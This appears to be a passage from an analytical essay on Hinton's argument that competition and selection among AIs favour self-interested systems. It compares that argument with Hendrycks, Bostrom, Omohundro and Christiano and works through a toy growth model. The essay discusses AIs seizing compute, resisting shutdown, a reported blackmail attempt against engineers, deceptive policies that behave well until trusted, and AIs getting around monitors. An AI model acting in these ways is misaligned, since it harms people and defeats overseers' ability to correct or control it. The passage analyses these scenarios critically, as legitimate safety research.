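| Late May 2026 | Sana AI Summit, New York | Companies | The smartest AI | Intelligence | AIs "aren't nice beings" to them | Quotations and paraphrase from Lichtenberg |
| By mid-June 2026 | Kantrowitz interview | Companies | Smarter chatbots | Intelligence | AIs may not care about them | Verbatim excerpt from CEOInterviews |

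In 2023 Hinton hoped that people could keep AIs caring much more about people than about themselves, and he told Kantrowitz almost the same thing in 2026. But his explanation of why this might fail had changed.

### Is the version about companies the same argument?

In Hinton's June 2024 version of the argument, a self-interested AI gets ahead by taking data centers for itself. In the 2026 version, companies do the selecting by selling the AIs they find capable and building the next ones along similar lines. Like dog breeders, they can select for a gentle temperament if they want one. Self-interest therefore gives an AI no advantage by itself. It would spread only if more self-interested AIs were also more capable or more profitable, which Hinton doesn't claim in the quoted remarks.

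Hinton's complaint is mostly about neglect. He told Kantrowitz that "almost no resources" go into making AIs care about people, and in New York he said that nobody was putting much effort into it. If companies ignore how an AI feels about people, the result could be good or bad. That is worrying when the AI is much smarter than its makers, but it differs from a process that steadily makes AIs worse.

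The comparison with chimpanzees suggests something stronger, because being nasty to the other band is supposed to have helped a band win. For AI companies to be in the same position, an AI that cared less about people would have to help its company beat the others. This could happen if a scrupulous AI turned down profitable work, or if a company spent six months making its AI kinder and lost customers to one that hadn't. But showing that it does happen would take evidence beyond the analogy.

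The comparison also changes which trait is selected for. A band that was good at fighting needed members who would take risks for each other, so competition would have favoured loyalty within the band as well as hostility to outsiders. The chatbot that grabs data centers isn't loyal to anyone. It is also unclear who would belong to an AI's band. If the band consisted of the AI's own copies, people would be outsiders. If it consisted of the company and its customers, many people would be insiders, and the danger would be mainly to everyone else.

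In other ways the newer version is better. It doesn't require an AI that can seize a data center, since companies are already racing. It also makes it easier to explain how a trait passes from one AI to its successors, because a company that has found a successful way of training a model will probably reuse much of it.

The New York version also leaves people more room to act. In the two-chatbots version, the AIs compete among themselves and people can only watch. In New York, Hinton said that people can still make beings that care about them, and that someone interested in the future of humanity, rather than in getting to a trillion dollars quickly, might try "lots and lots of bets" in the hope of developing better beings. That would still be variation followed by selection, but a person would be selecting for kindness.

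These two arguments are related but distinct. Evidence that customers prefer considerate AIs would count against the version about companies, but it would hardly affect the June 2024 version, in which the AIs no longer need customers to get data centers. The arguments could also describe two stages of one process, in which the race between companies produces powerful AIs that nobody has tried very hard to make kind, and then those AIs compete with each other and the most self-interested one wins. Hinton's quoted remarks from 2026 don't combine the arguments this way.

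### Marcus's reply that these aren't beings

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about language models, replied to Hinton a few days after the New York event. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying that researchers are creating "interactive fiction that is trained to predict the language of actual beings", not beings, and that Hinton should know better. As Lichtenberg explains the argument, consciousness is a matter of internal states, so nobody can establish that a model experiences anything by observing that it talks like a person. Marcus also cited Pope Leo XIV, who had said that true comprehension comes from experience.

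Hinton thinks that AIs are conscious. According to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he told Kantrowitz that he doesn't talk about this much because it "puts people off from the other safety messages". His reasons are more careful than Marcus's reply suggests. In Geneva he described a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that points at objects. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, so the chatbot points to one side of the object. When it learns about the prism, it says that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton argues that it is using "subjective experience" exactly as people do, to say how the world would have to be for its perception to be correct. He therefore rejects the idea that subjective experience is something inside a private theatre that machines lack.

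The example shows that a machine could use the phrase correctly, but not that it feels anything. Marcus could reply that the machine learned the phrase from people who do. They disagree about what consciousness is, and a chatbot's behaviour won't settle that.

The selection argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are a new kind of being. Viruses evolve, and nobody thinks that a virus has experiences or wants anything. If some versions of a piece of interactive fiction consistently acquired more data centers than others, it wouldn't matter whether any of them were conscious. Lichtenberg writes that much of the urgency "deflates" if Hinton is wrong about AIs being a new kind of being. That may be true of questions about what people owe to AIs, but the question of power-seeking would be no less urgent.

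A better objection comes from the word "fiction". If a model seems self-interested only because it is playing a self-interested character, it may stop as soon as a user asks for a different character. Selection would have little effect on a trait that comes and goes like this. But the objection depends on models continuing to imitate human text. In New York, Hinton compared them to AlphaGo, a program that started by copying expert players of the board game Go and became far better than them once it generated its own training data. He expects language models to improve in a similar way, by reasoning from what they believe and correcting the contradictions they find. The habits of a system that learned mostly this way would depend less on the human writing it started from and more on what its training rewarded.

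## What are the steps, and which premises did he leave unstated?

The list below sets out Hinton's two-chatbots example. The lines marked "stated" all come from what he told BNN Bloomberg, but he spoke there of chatbots, and the competing superintelligences come from Gardels's account of the Romanes Lecture. The lines marked "supplied" are a reconstruction of what he must have been assuming.

1. Several superintelligent AIs exist at the same time. *Stated.*
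2. None of them has already won. *Supplied.*
3. They differ in how self-interested they are. *Stated.*
4. An AI can take compute that people would otherwise allocate. *Supplied.*
5. The more self-interested AIs acquire more compute. *Stated.*
6. Acquiring compute pays an AI better than cooperating does. *Supplied.*
7. More compute makes an AI smarter. *Stated.*
8. An AI's self-interest persists through retraining and copying. *Supplied.*
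9. So the most competitive AI wins. *Stated.*
10. The process moves too fast for people to correct it. *Supplied.*
11. Whatever makes an AI win against other AIs also makes it harmful to people. *Supplied.*
12. So people lose, whichever AI wins. *Stated.*

Hinton introduced line 9 as something everybody knows from evolution. But if "competitive" just means good at winning, the line is true of every contest, including one that the kindest AI wins. The line supports his argument only if the most competitive AI is also the most self-interested, and he needs the earlier lines to establish that.

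### What fails without each premise

Hinton's argument assumes that there will be more than one superintelligence and that they will differ, since competition can't select among identical ones. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a world where AIs are nearly identical. A trustworthy company discovers how to make human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that others have little reason to develop their own, so nearly every AI has the character the company's researchers intended. He thinks this is highly improbable, because users will adapt AIs to different jobs and some will impose weaker rules than others. That seems right, at least for small differences, which are all Hinton's example requires.

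Hinton's argument also depends on the contest still being open when a more selfish AI appears, which is less obvious. Suppose one AI has a year's head start and already runs on most of the world's data centers by then. The rival may be too late, and the character of the dominant AI would then depend on which came first. Selection also stops once one AI has won, so Hinton's argument implies that a long contest among many AIs would be more dangerous than a short one between two.

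If people decide how much compute each AI gets, an AI has to please them to grow, and self-interest doesn't help it in itself. So the argument depends heavily on whether AIs can take compute for themselves. Hendrycks imagines companies giving successful AIs vague, open-ended tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire people. An AI with a bank account could legally rent data centers, and its owners might not notice for months that it was renting more than the job needed. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich criticise Hendrycks's argument but agree that AIs which competed and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. Their main objection is that as long as people remain in charge, they can select for other traits.

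A contest for compute selects for acquisitiveness. It selects for self-interest only if the two traits tend to go together, which Hinton assumes. They can occur separately. An AI that cared above all about staying as it is might not want more compute even if it could take it, because extra training would change it. An AI with no interest in itself but a strong commitment to curing cancer might take every data center it could get, and it would beat the cautious one.

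The argument also assumes that acquiring more resources helps an AI outcompete its rivals. But an AI that grabs data centers gives its rivals a reason to combine against it and the owners a reason to cut the power. If two moderate AIs share what they have and refuse to deal with a greedy one, the greedy one may end up with less than either. Hendrycks accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as it did in ants, but argues that AI development isn't a situation where it would. If he is wrong, competition could be just as fierce, but the AI best at keeping its partners might win. Hinton's example can't settle this, because it involves only two chatbots and neither has anyone to ally with.

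The claim that more compute makes an AI smarter is much safer, though Hinton accepted it reluctantly. He told Sana's podcast that his student Ilya Sutskever was always preaching that a bigger network would work better. Hinton thought this "a bit of a copout", but later decided that Sutskever was basically right. But he credits the scale of the data as well as the computation, and his chatbot wants data centers "to look at data with". An AI that doubled its data centers without finding more data might gain much less. If extra compute didn't make AIs smarter at all, the argument would be weaker but wouldn't fail, since an AI with more machines could still run more copies of itself and do more work than its rivals. Hinton also doesn't state the assumption that a smarter AI is better at getting compute. It's a modest assumption, but without it an early advantage might not grow.

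The premise that self-interest persists is harder to grant. If an AI uses its new data centers to train further, the training changes its connection strengths, which its dispositions depend on. Training that makes it more capable could therefore also make it more or less self-interested. An exact copy would keep every trait, but copying alone doesn't change what the AI has learned. Hendrycks points out that even developers who train a new AI from scratch reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before. That is a good reason to expect successive AIs to resemble each other in general, but whether they share a level of self-interest depends on whether it comes from the parts that developers reuse.

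Boudry and Friederich add that improvements spread from one developer's systems to another's, which mixes the lines of descent, and that designers may replace a whole system instead of altering it slightly. Suppose a selfish AI pulls ahead because of a better training method. If a rival company can copy the method without copying the selfishness, the selfish AI loses its advantage. They also class growth without clear reproduction, such as the growth of empires, as only a marginal case of natural selection. Hinton's two chatbots fit this description, because one of them gets bigger and neither has offspring. This weakens the inference from what evolution did to chimpanzees over thousands of generations to what it would do to chatbots, though it doesn't refute Hinton, since empires have conquered their neighbours.

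Even if all of this holds and a selfish AI is pulling ahead, people could still retrain it or switch it off, unless they notice too late or it stops them. Hendrycks suggests that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime, with AIs modifying their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Programs that edit and copy themselves might reach those speeds, but the growth Hinton describes would probably be slower, because training a large model takes weeks or months and building a data center usually takes longer. So people might well have some time to react. But Hendrycks also expects AI to be able to persuade its overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability, and in that case the extra time would help little.

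Finally, the conclusion follows only if an AI that is good at beating other AIs is also bad for people. An AI could in principle be ruthless towards rival AIs and devoted to people, as a guard dog can be fierce with other dogs and gentle with its family. In that case the most competitive AI would win and people might be fine. The best reason to expect otherwise is that people also need some of what the AIs would be competing for, such as electricity and land, so an AI that always takes more will eventually take it from them.

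Hinton said that people would be "left in the dust", which could mean something milder than extinction. Two weeks earlier, speaking to Thompson, he had imagined an AI that gives people what they want but leaves them no control. The selection argument supports this kind of outcome better than it supports extinction, because an AI that holds nearly all the compute has most of the control whether or not it intends to harm people.

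### Do the AIs have to want to win?

Hinton's example, like Gardels's account of the Romanes Lecture, combines two explanations of why self-interested AIs come out ahead. One is sorting, in which the AIs already differ, and those that happen to acquire more compute grow or multiply while the others fall behind, whatever any of them intends. The other is planning, in which each AI works out that more compute would serve its purposes and tries to get it.

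Hinton told BNN Bloomberg that the more self-interested chatbot will grab more data centers "because it knows it can get smarter" with them, which is planning. Two sentences later, he said that evolution has kicked in and the most competitive chatbot wins, which sounds like selection.

The example would work even if the AI didn't know that more machines could make it smarter. Suppose two chatbots can request extra machines whenever a job runs slowly, and one has developed a habit in training of asking sooner. That chatbot will end up with more machines. Hinton described a similarly blind process to Mounk when he explained a slow way of training a network to recognise birds. Somebody changes one connection strength slightly, tests the network on a few hundred images, and keeps the change if the network does better. Hinton called this "a kind of evolutionary learning algorithm". He thought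 it would work eventually, after billions of years, and it doesn't require any individual connection to contain knowledge of birds. A person selects which changes to keep, but the changes themselves are undirected, like mutations.

Without the evolution, the selfish chatbot would have only a slightly better reason to grab data centers than a chatbot that cared only about its users. The second chatbot would also know that more data centers would make it smarter, and that being smarter would help it serve its users. So the more Hinton relies on what the chatbots know, the less their difference in self-interest matters.

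Planning therefore doesn't need most of lines 3 and 8, because any sufficiently smart AI could reach the same conclusion on its own, whatever its predecessors were like. Planning could also begin before any contest, whereas sorting needs at least one round in which acquisitiveness gives an AI an advantage. But sorting doesn't require the AIs to be smart or to want anything.

Deliberate planning and selection can also work together. A farmer buys his neighbour's field on purpose, and after a century the families who wanted land most may own most of the valley. Hinton may well have had something like this in mind. But the families have to pass on their ambition. Similarly, an AI's ambition has to survive retraining, however well the AI plans.

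Hendrycks mostly means sorting. He calls an AI selfish if its behaviour spreads its own information at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent. His examples from nature include the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without any plan, makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter AIs that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control.

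*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* defines selfish traits broadly, as ones that "expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans". This makes selfish AIs easy to find, but because the definition includes harm to people, anyone using it has to show that competition favours traits that harm people. A chatbot that took data centers from another chatbot wouldn't count as selfish in this sense unless people lost something too.

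### How the argument differs from the subgoal argument

Two imaginary cases help to separate the subgoal argument from selection.

Suppose an AI with no rivals runs a country's electricity grid and is instructed to prevent blackouts. It may work out that it would do this better if it also controlled the power stations' budgets, and better still if nobody could switch it off. The subgoal argument applies here, but the selection argument doesn't, because selection requires competitors.

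Suppose a few thousand simple scheduling programs that can't plan share a computing center. Some request more machines than they need, so their jobs finish sooner, and users copy the settings of whichever programs finish soonest. After a year, most of the programs will be requesting too many machines. The subgoal argument doesn't apply here, since no program sets itself any goals, but acquisitive behaviour has spread anyway. It wouldn't have spread if every program had started with the same settings, or if users had picked settings at random.

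Hinton's scenario mixes these cases. Superintelligences could certainly plan, so both arguments might apply to a population of them, and an observer would find it hard to tell which process had made a particular AI seek power. One clue would be how the AI behaves when more control stops being useful. If the grid AI wants control only to prevent blackouts, it should lose interest in control that doesn't help with that. Selection can produce a drive that persists even when it isn't useful, much as people still crave sugar when they have plenty to eat. Boudry and Friederich take Hendrycks to be predicting instinctive drives of this sort, for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Better instructions might fix the grid AI, but they might do little for an AI with an evolved drive for control.

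In an essay for Quillette (2026), Boudry argues that people who worry about AI have focused on the subgoal argument and neglected selection. The idea behind the subgoal argument is usually called instrumental convergence, and he thinks it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking connects to motivation. He describes selection, by contrast, as a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures that works as well in computers as in living things. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". The remark shows why an AI with a task has a reason to survive, but an AI could recognise that reason and not act on it.

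Boudry is right that selection is the better-established mechanism. But it works only under certain conditions, and he and Friederich argue in their paper that AI development may meet them quite loosely. The subgoal argument assumes less, since it needs only one AI that has a goal, can plan, and acts on its plans.

### Where would the first self-interested AI come from?

In biology, selection produces selfish behaviour, but in Hinton's argument self-interest comes before selection. "As soon as they've got self-interest, you'll get evolution kicking in", he told BNN Bloomberg. He therefore needs some other explanation for how the first self-interested AI arises.

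The source he gave in that interview was built-in self-preservation, which lets a chatbot keep working through problems such as a disruption at a data center. This is a weak starting point, because an online service that switches to another data center when one fails only restores the capacity it had. Like the battle robot that runs away, it doesn't try to gain more.

The subgoal argument better explains why a chatbot would want more data centers. It implies that every capable AI has a reason to survive and gain resources, but that reason is stronger for some tasks than for others, so AIs might still differ in ways that selection could act on. An AI that books a flight needs to last a few minutes, while one that manages a pension fund may need to last for decades and could nearly always use more computing power. AIs with long, open-ended tasks might therefore seek more resources than others,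 even if developers had built them all identically.

But this acquisitiveness depends on the task. If somebody asks the pension AI to book a flight, it will have no more use for survival than any other AI booking that flight, unless further training on pension work has left it with a lasting habit that selection could spread.

Self-interest might also arise by accident in training, for example if a model imitates the people whose writing it learned from. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a summary of another conversation between Hinton and Thompson, reports Hinton's claim that language models were already attempting to blackmail engineers who might shut them down. If a model does this regularly, and its successors do too, that may be the initial self-interest the selection argument needs, whether the model reasoned its way to blackmail or copied it from fiction.

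In principle, then, the selection argument doesn't require the subgoal argument or built-in self-preservation. Selection can start from any lasting difference in how much compute AIs acquire, just as the earliest living things evolved without any wish to survive. Hinton's version does rely on the subgoal argument, because it starts with a chatbot that deliberately pursues a goal.

The selection argument still adds a separate worry. Suppose 99 out of 100 developers trained the desire for control out of their AIs. The subgoal argument would then give little reason to fear those 99 developers' AIs, but according to the selection argument, the remaining developer's AI could outgrow all the others. Hendrycks also concludes that success by some developers isn't enough if others build less altruistic AIs that can outcompete the altruistic ones.

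## Who had argued this before, and did they supply the missing premises?

Within four years of the publication of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper printed a letter predicting that evolving machines would rule over people. Later writers supplied some of the premises missing from Hinton's version, such as where the first self-interested AI comes from and why its self-interest would survive retraining. None of them supplies every missing premise, and some of what they wrote counts against his conclusion.

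### Butler's useful machines

Samuel Butler, an Englishman who spent four years in New Zealand and later became known as a novelist, wrote the letter. He got hold of Darwin's book soon after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. In it, Butler asked what kind of creature would succeed people as rulers of the earth, and he thought people were already building it.

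In Butler's account, machines evolve by a process like natural selection in animals and plants, because people keep the machines that serve them well and build more like them. Hinton's 2026 version is similar, with companies doing the selecting.

Butler imagined that machines would rule without ambition or avarice and treat people about as well as people treat their horses and dogs, because the machines would still need people to build and repair them. People would lose control anyway, since more of them would spend their lives tending machines. If he was right, people could lose control of the winning AI even if it wasn't self-interested. Self-interest would matter more to how it treated them afterwards. But the good treatment depended on the machines needing people, and Butler noticed that machines were already helping to make other machines.

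He also pointed out that machines often shrink as they improve. Watches developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he thought they might one day drive clocks to extinction. In Hinton's argument, the chatbot with the most data centers wins, but a rival that could do the same work with a tenth of the compute might beat it.

It is hard to tell how serious Butler was. He joked about a "fertile union between two steam engines" and ended by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that was impossible, he wrote, people were already enslaved.

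### Bostrom, Omohundro and Christiano

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried about what competition could eliminate in a future where minds run on computers and can copy themselves. In one scenario, minds gain an advantage by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. In another, minds that spend time on play or friendship lose out to minds that only work.

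Nobody in these scenarios has to be hostile. The things people value disappear because they use up resources and don't help anyone compete. Applied to Hinton's argument, this gives a reason to think that whatever wins the competition among AIs will be bad for people. An AI that uses resources to look after people has fewer left for competing, though the disadvantage could be very small if looking after people takes few resources.

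Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level, such as a world government or a superintelligent AI, that could stop competition from eroding what people value. So he didn't think a contest with only one winner was bad in itself. Such a contest would be bad in Hinton's example because of the trait that decides who wins.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) explained why he expected sufficiently advanced AIs of any design to have certain tendencies, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. An AI could acquire resources by discovery and trade as well as by theft and fraud. This is an early version of the subgoal argument. Rivals matter in it because they may hold or want the same resources, but they don't determine which kinds of AI come to exist.

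Omohundro's most useful contribution to the selection argument is his prediction that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions, the scores by which they rank outcomes, from modification. An AI that had seized data centers and was training its own successor would therefore try to give the successor the same goals. This is probably the best answer to the objection that retraining might remove self-interest. It doesn't help if developers control the retraining, and it applies equally to kind AIs, which would try to preserve their kindness.

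In a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost all sufficiently powerful AIs would converge on one architecture as they learned and improved themselves. That would leave selection fewer differences to act on.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested how the first power-seeking AI might arise by accident. He describes training as a search through an enormous number of policies, or ways of behaving, that keeps the ones that score well. Some of these might happen to seek influence, and one that also understands its situation will try to score well, because that is how it gets deployed and trusted. Developers who look only at the scores can't tell it from an honest policy. After deployment, it has a reason to keep behaving well until it no longer needs anyone's approval.

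This is a better source of self-interest than the built-in self-preservation in Hinton's two-chatbots example, because no designer has to choose it. It could also happen inside a single company, without a second superintelligence. But Christiano said he didn't know how often training would find influence-seeking policies. If honest policies are much easier to find, his mechanism might rarely start.

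### How Hendrycks argues for the three conditions

Hendrycks is the only one of these writers who tries to show that AIs meet all the conditions for natural selection. He released *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* in March 2023, almost a year before the Romanes Lecture. He takes the conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin and calls heritability "retention".

He expects variation because many useful AIs already exist and because specialists do better than a single general design. Armies and companies will want AIs with different goals, and a group of different AIs tends to make more accurate predictions than one AI. These are good reasons to expect AIs to differ in skills but weaker reasons to expect them to differ in self-interest, since a weather model and a legal assistant could be equally unselfish. His point that some companies will give their AIs weaker rules supports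 the argument better.

On retention, Hendrycks sets a low bar. He says that any similarity between one generation of AIs and the next is enough for evolution to apply, and he cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes in a population. Let $z_i$ be the self-interest of AI $i$, $w_i$ the number of successors it leaves, and $\Delta z_i$ the average difference in self-interest between those successors and the AI itself. If a bar marks an average over the population, the equation is

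$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar w}$$

The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of anything that makes successors differ from their predecessors, such as retraining.

Hendrycks is right that selection can operate when retention is imperfect, but that doesn't settle whether the population will become more or less selfish. Suppose one AI scores 2 for self-interest and leaves one successor, while another scores 4 and leaves three. If the successors are exact copies, average self-interest rises from 3 to 3.5. But if retraining takes one point off every successor, the average falls to 2.5, even though the successors still resemble their predecessors and the more selfish AI still leaves more of them.

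His own appendix contains a stricter condition, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, that AIs must retain the trait "without developmental bias". This rules out a steady push in one direction, like the one in the example. The stricter conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so evolution could still happen if AIs don't meet them. But developers train their models to behave in particular ways, and that kind of push could cancel the effect of selection, or add to it if the training rewarded ruthlessness.

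To support the premise of differential success, Hendrycks asks readers to imagine two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other tied into a company's daily operations. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second survives to influence later AIs, even if it never planned to. He adds that people may adopt an AI that only seems useful, and that an AI with more influence and resources may do its job better, which gives its owner a reason to keep it.

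Hendrycks explains how self-interest could make an AI more successful commercially, which Hinton didn't do in his 2026 remarks. An AI told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it. It may obey the law nearly all the time and still do better over a year, because it takes the few profitable illegal opportunities that the other refuses. But this works only if customers and courts don't punish it enough to outweigh the gains when it gets caught.

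He also points out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had explicit rules that people could inspect, but developers later moved to neural networks, which perform better and are harder to understand. This is evidence that developers give up safety-related properties for performance, but it doesn't show that AIs became more selfish. A population of AIs that are hard to understand could still be considerate.

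### Who does the selecting?

In most of Hendrycks's story, people choose which AIs to buy, copy and keep running, whereas in Hinton's two-chatbots version the AIs take the data centers. Hendrycks does describe a later stage in which AIs design their successors and could give them compute, but it comes after years of people handing over decisions because their competitors are doing the same. He therefore explains in more detail how AIs come to control resources that people used to allocate, which is the least developed part of Hinton's account.

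The word "natural" is also harder to justify when people do the selecting. If a farmer breeds a gentler dog, biologists call that artificial selection. Hendrycks replies that companies under pressure have little real choice, so an engineer who picks the most competitive AI is carrying out natural selection. He suggests that nearly all industrial AI development works this way. This seems too broad to be a useful test, because a company that sells very considerate AIs to meet customer demand would also be carrying out natural selection. Boudry and Friederich dispute this part of Hendrycks's argument in particular.

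### Why he expects selfish traits

Hendrycks examines the ways evolution has produced cooperation and asks whether each would protect people. Animals help partners who can return the favour, but people may have little to offer much smarter AIs. Animals also help their relatives, but he notes that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs. He thinks competition between groups would probably make AIs loyal to each other rather than to people, much as chimpanzees are kind to their own troop and vicious towards others. He doesn't rely on AIs reasoning their way to morality either, because an AI could know what is right and not do it.

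These points mostly concern whether AIs would cooperate with people. Hendrycks thinks AIs might well cooperate with each other, and he often calls an AI selfish if it is altruistic towards other AIs but not towards people. That's a different trait from the one in Hinton's example, where one chatbot is more self-interested than another.

The difference matters because Hendrycks doubts that the greediest AI would win. He writes in his appendix that an agent that hoards power may not survive, and that it might do better to give up some power and create other agents that help each other. He gives the example of elephants, which evolve to be smaller and less powerful where there are no predators. Selfishness in his sense therefore doesn't always lead to power-seeking, whereas Hinton infers one directly from the other. If Hendrycks is right, a contest among AIs could end with a closely cooperating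 family of them rather than a single dominant AI. People might lose to that family too, but the process would look quite different from one chatbot taking over data centers.

Hendrycks treats evolution among AIs as more or less assured, and says the open question is how strong the selection pressure will be. He expects it to be strong if AIs adapt quickly, vary a lot and compete hard. This position is more careful than the paper's title suggests. It also means that showing AIs evolve wouldn't be enough to show that people will lose control of them.

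### The countermeasures

His first proposal is to train AIs towards better objectives. He illustrates the difficulty with a story about a dog in Paris in 1908 that got a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and later began pushing children in to rescue them. One possible improvement is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories and follows the deal they reach. Objectives can still fail if an AI behaves well only during tests, like the Volkswagen cars whose software cut emissions when it detected an emissions test.

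He therefore also wants developers to look inside AIs for signs of deception, and to add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions. AIs may evolve ways around these too. An AI might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan is safe, so checking its honesty wouldn't reveal the danger. He compares the measures to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but can block the light together.

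The countermeasure closest to Hinton's scenario is what Hendrycks calls an AI Leviathan, a group of AIs that band together, with people's help, to stop any one AI from dominating. Human groups have often dealt with would-be tyrants this way. This approach works only while no AI is stronger than the rest combined, so if having more compute does help an AI take still more, the group would have to act early. Its members might also turn on people together.

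These measures don't reduce the competition itself. To do that, Hendrycks proposes regulation like that of aviation, and cooperation between countries and companies. He also wants AIs to have no rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs survive. Aviation regulation has worked very well, but an air crash is obvious to everyone, while a slow increase in AIs' self-interest might not be.

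### Did Hinton take the idea from any of them?

There is no documented evidence that Hinton took the argument from earlier writers. In Geneva in May 2024 he said that he became acutely aware of the threat at the beginning of 2023, and that around March he started talking to other people who were scared of it, who encouraged him to go public. He named one of them, "Roger Gross" in Digital Watch's transcript, who must be his Toronto colleague Roger Grosse. In that answer he attributes his fear to the advantages of digital computation and doesn't mention natural selection.

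Hendrycks released his paper in the same month. The clearest link between the two men is that Hendrycks quotes Hinton twice, once on the poor record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones and once on humanity as a passing phase. He added the second quotation after the paper's first release. Hinton isn't among the eight people Hendrycks thanks for help and feedback, though he may have read the paper later.

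On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Hendrycks both signed it, so Hinton had certainly come across Hendrycks's organisation by then, but the statement doesn't mention competition among AIs. Hinton had met Bostrom much earlier. In 2015 Raffi Khatchadourian described a conversation between them in *The New Yorker*, in which Hinton said he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. He was worried about people misusing AI rather than about selection among AIs.

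Hinton's autumn 2023 abstract doesn't include the argument, which is weak evidence that Hendrycks hadn't influenced him by then. Hinton could still have read the paper, or heard about it from someone else, over the following winter.

Hinton and Hendrycks both use a pair of AIs to explain selection, and both bring up chimpanzees. These similarities are weak support for treating Hendrycks's paper as the detailed version of Hinton's argument, as some readers have, because a pair is the simplest way to illustrate selection and chimpanzees are a standard example of violence between groups. The most distinctive part of Hinton's argument, the feedback between data centers and intelligence, isn't central to Hendrycks's.

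Someone could reach this argument without borrowing it. Hendrycks cites Omohundro, but not Butler's letter, Bostrom's 2004 essay or Christiano's. Hinton is the son of an entomologist and has spent his career comparing machines with evolved brains, so he could easily have thought of it on his own.

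## Under what conditions would the more acquisitive AI come to dominate?

Hinton gave no numbers when he described the two chatbots to BNN Bloomberg. The simple model below adds some for illustration, but Hinton didn't propose it and nobody has measured the quantities in it. In the model, a small difference between the AIs can be enough for one to end up with nearly all the compute. This requires three conditions that Hinton didn't state: the difference must survive retraining, nobody can be taking away too much of what the AI gains, and no rival can already be too far ahead.

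### A lasting difference in growth

Suppose that two AIs, A and B, each start with half of the compute. A is more acquisitive, so its holding grows by a factor of 1.10 in every period, while B's grows by 1.05. After $t$ periods, the ratio of A's holding to B's is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1.10^t}{0.5 \times 1.05^t} = \left(\frac{1.10}{1.05}\right)^t \approx 1.0476^t$$

A holds 90% of the compute when this ratio reaches 9, and 99% when it reaches 99. Taking logarithms gives

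$$t_{90} = \frac{\ln 9}{\ln(1.10/1.05)} \approx 47, \qquad t_{99} = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.10/1.05)} \approx 99$$

A would still reach 90% of the compute with a much smaller advantage in growth. If its holding grew by a factor of 1.06 per period instead of 1.10, it would get there after about 232 periods. A could also start with a much smaller share. If it were the only acquisitive AI among 100 and held 1% of the compute, it would reach 90% after about 146 periods at the original growth factors.

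How alarming this is depends on the length of a period, which the model doesn't specify. A needs about four years to get from half of the compute to 90% if a period is a month, but nearly half a century if it is a year, which would give people far more time to notice.

A, the more acquisitive AI, could come to dominate without seizing anything from B, simply by renting new machines sooner. By the time A holds 90% of their combined compute, B's compute has grown about tenfold and A's has grown 88-fold. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, noted that selection occurs even between two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use, as long as one divides faster.

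Lewontin also described a laboratory case in which an advantage depended entirely on the surroundings. Spiegelman and his colleagues got RNA molecules to copy themselves in a simple mixture of chemicals, and some of the copies contained mistakes. When the mixture included a substance that interferes with copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute. An acquisitive AI might likewise outgrow a modest one only where AIs can get compute on their own initiative. If a committee sets every AI's budget in advance, both could grow at the same rate.

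Evolutionary game theorists usually describe this kind of process with the replicator equation, in which a type spreads if it does better than the average of the population. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, give a standard account of it. For two types, if $x$ is A's share of the compute and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the rates at which the two holdings grow, the equation is

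$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(f_A - f_B)$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is largest when the two types are equally common, so A's share rises fastest then and slowly when either type is rare. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, apart from exact ties, only three outcomes are possible: one type takes over from any starting point, both persist in a stable mixture, or the winner depends on the types' initial shares. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ never change, the faster-growing type always takes over, as Hinton described. The other two outcomes become possible when growth rates depend on the types' shares.

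The equation describes a large population rather than two chatbots, so the model treats each unit of compute as a member of the population, with the character of whichever AI runs on it. This is convenient for counting, but it doesn't answer Boudry and Friederich's point about growth without reproduction.

### What retraining does to the advantage

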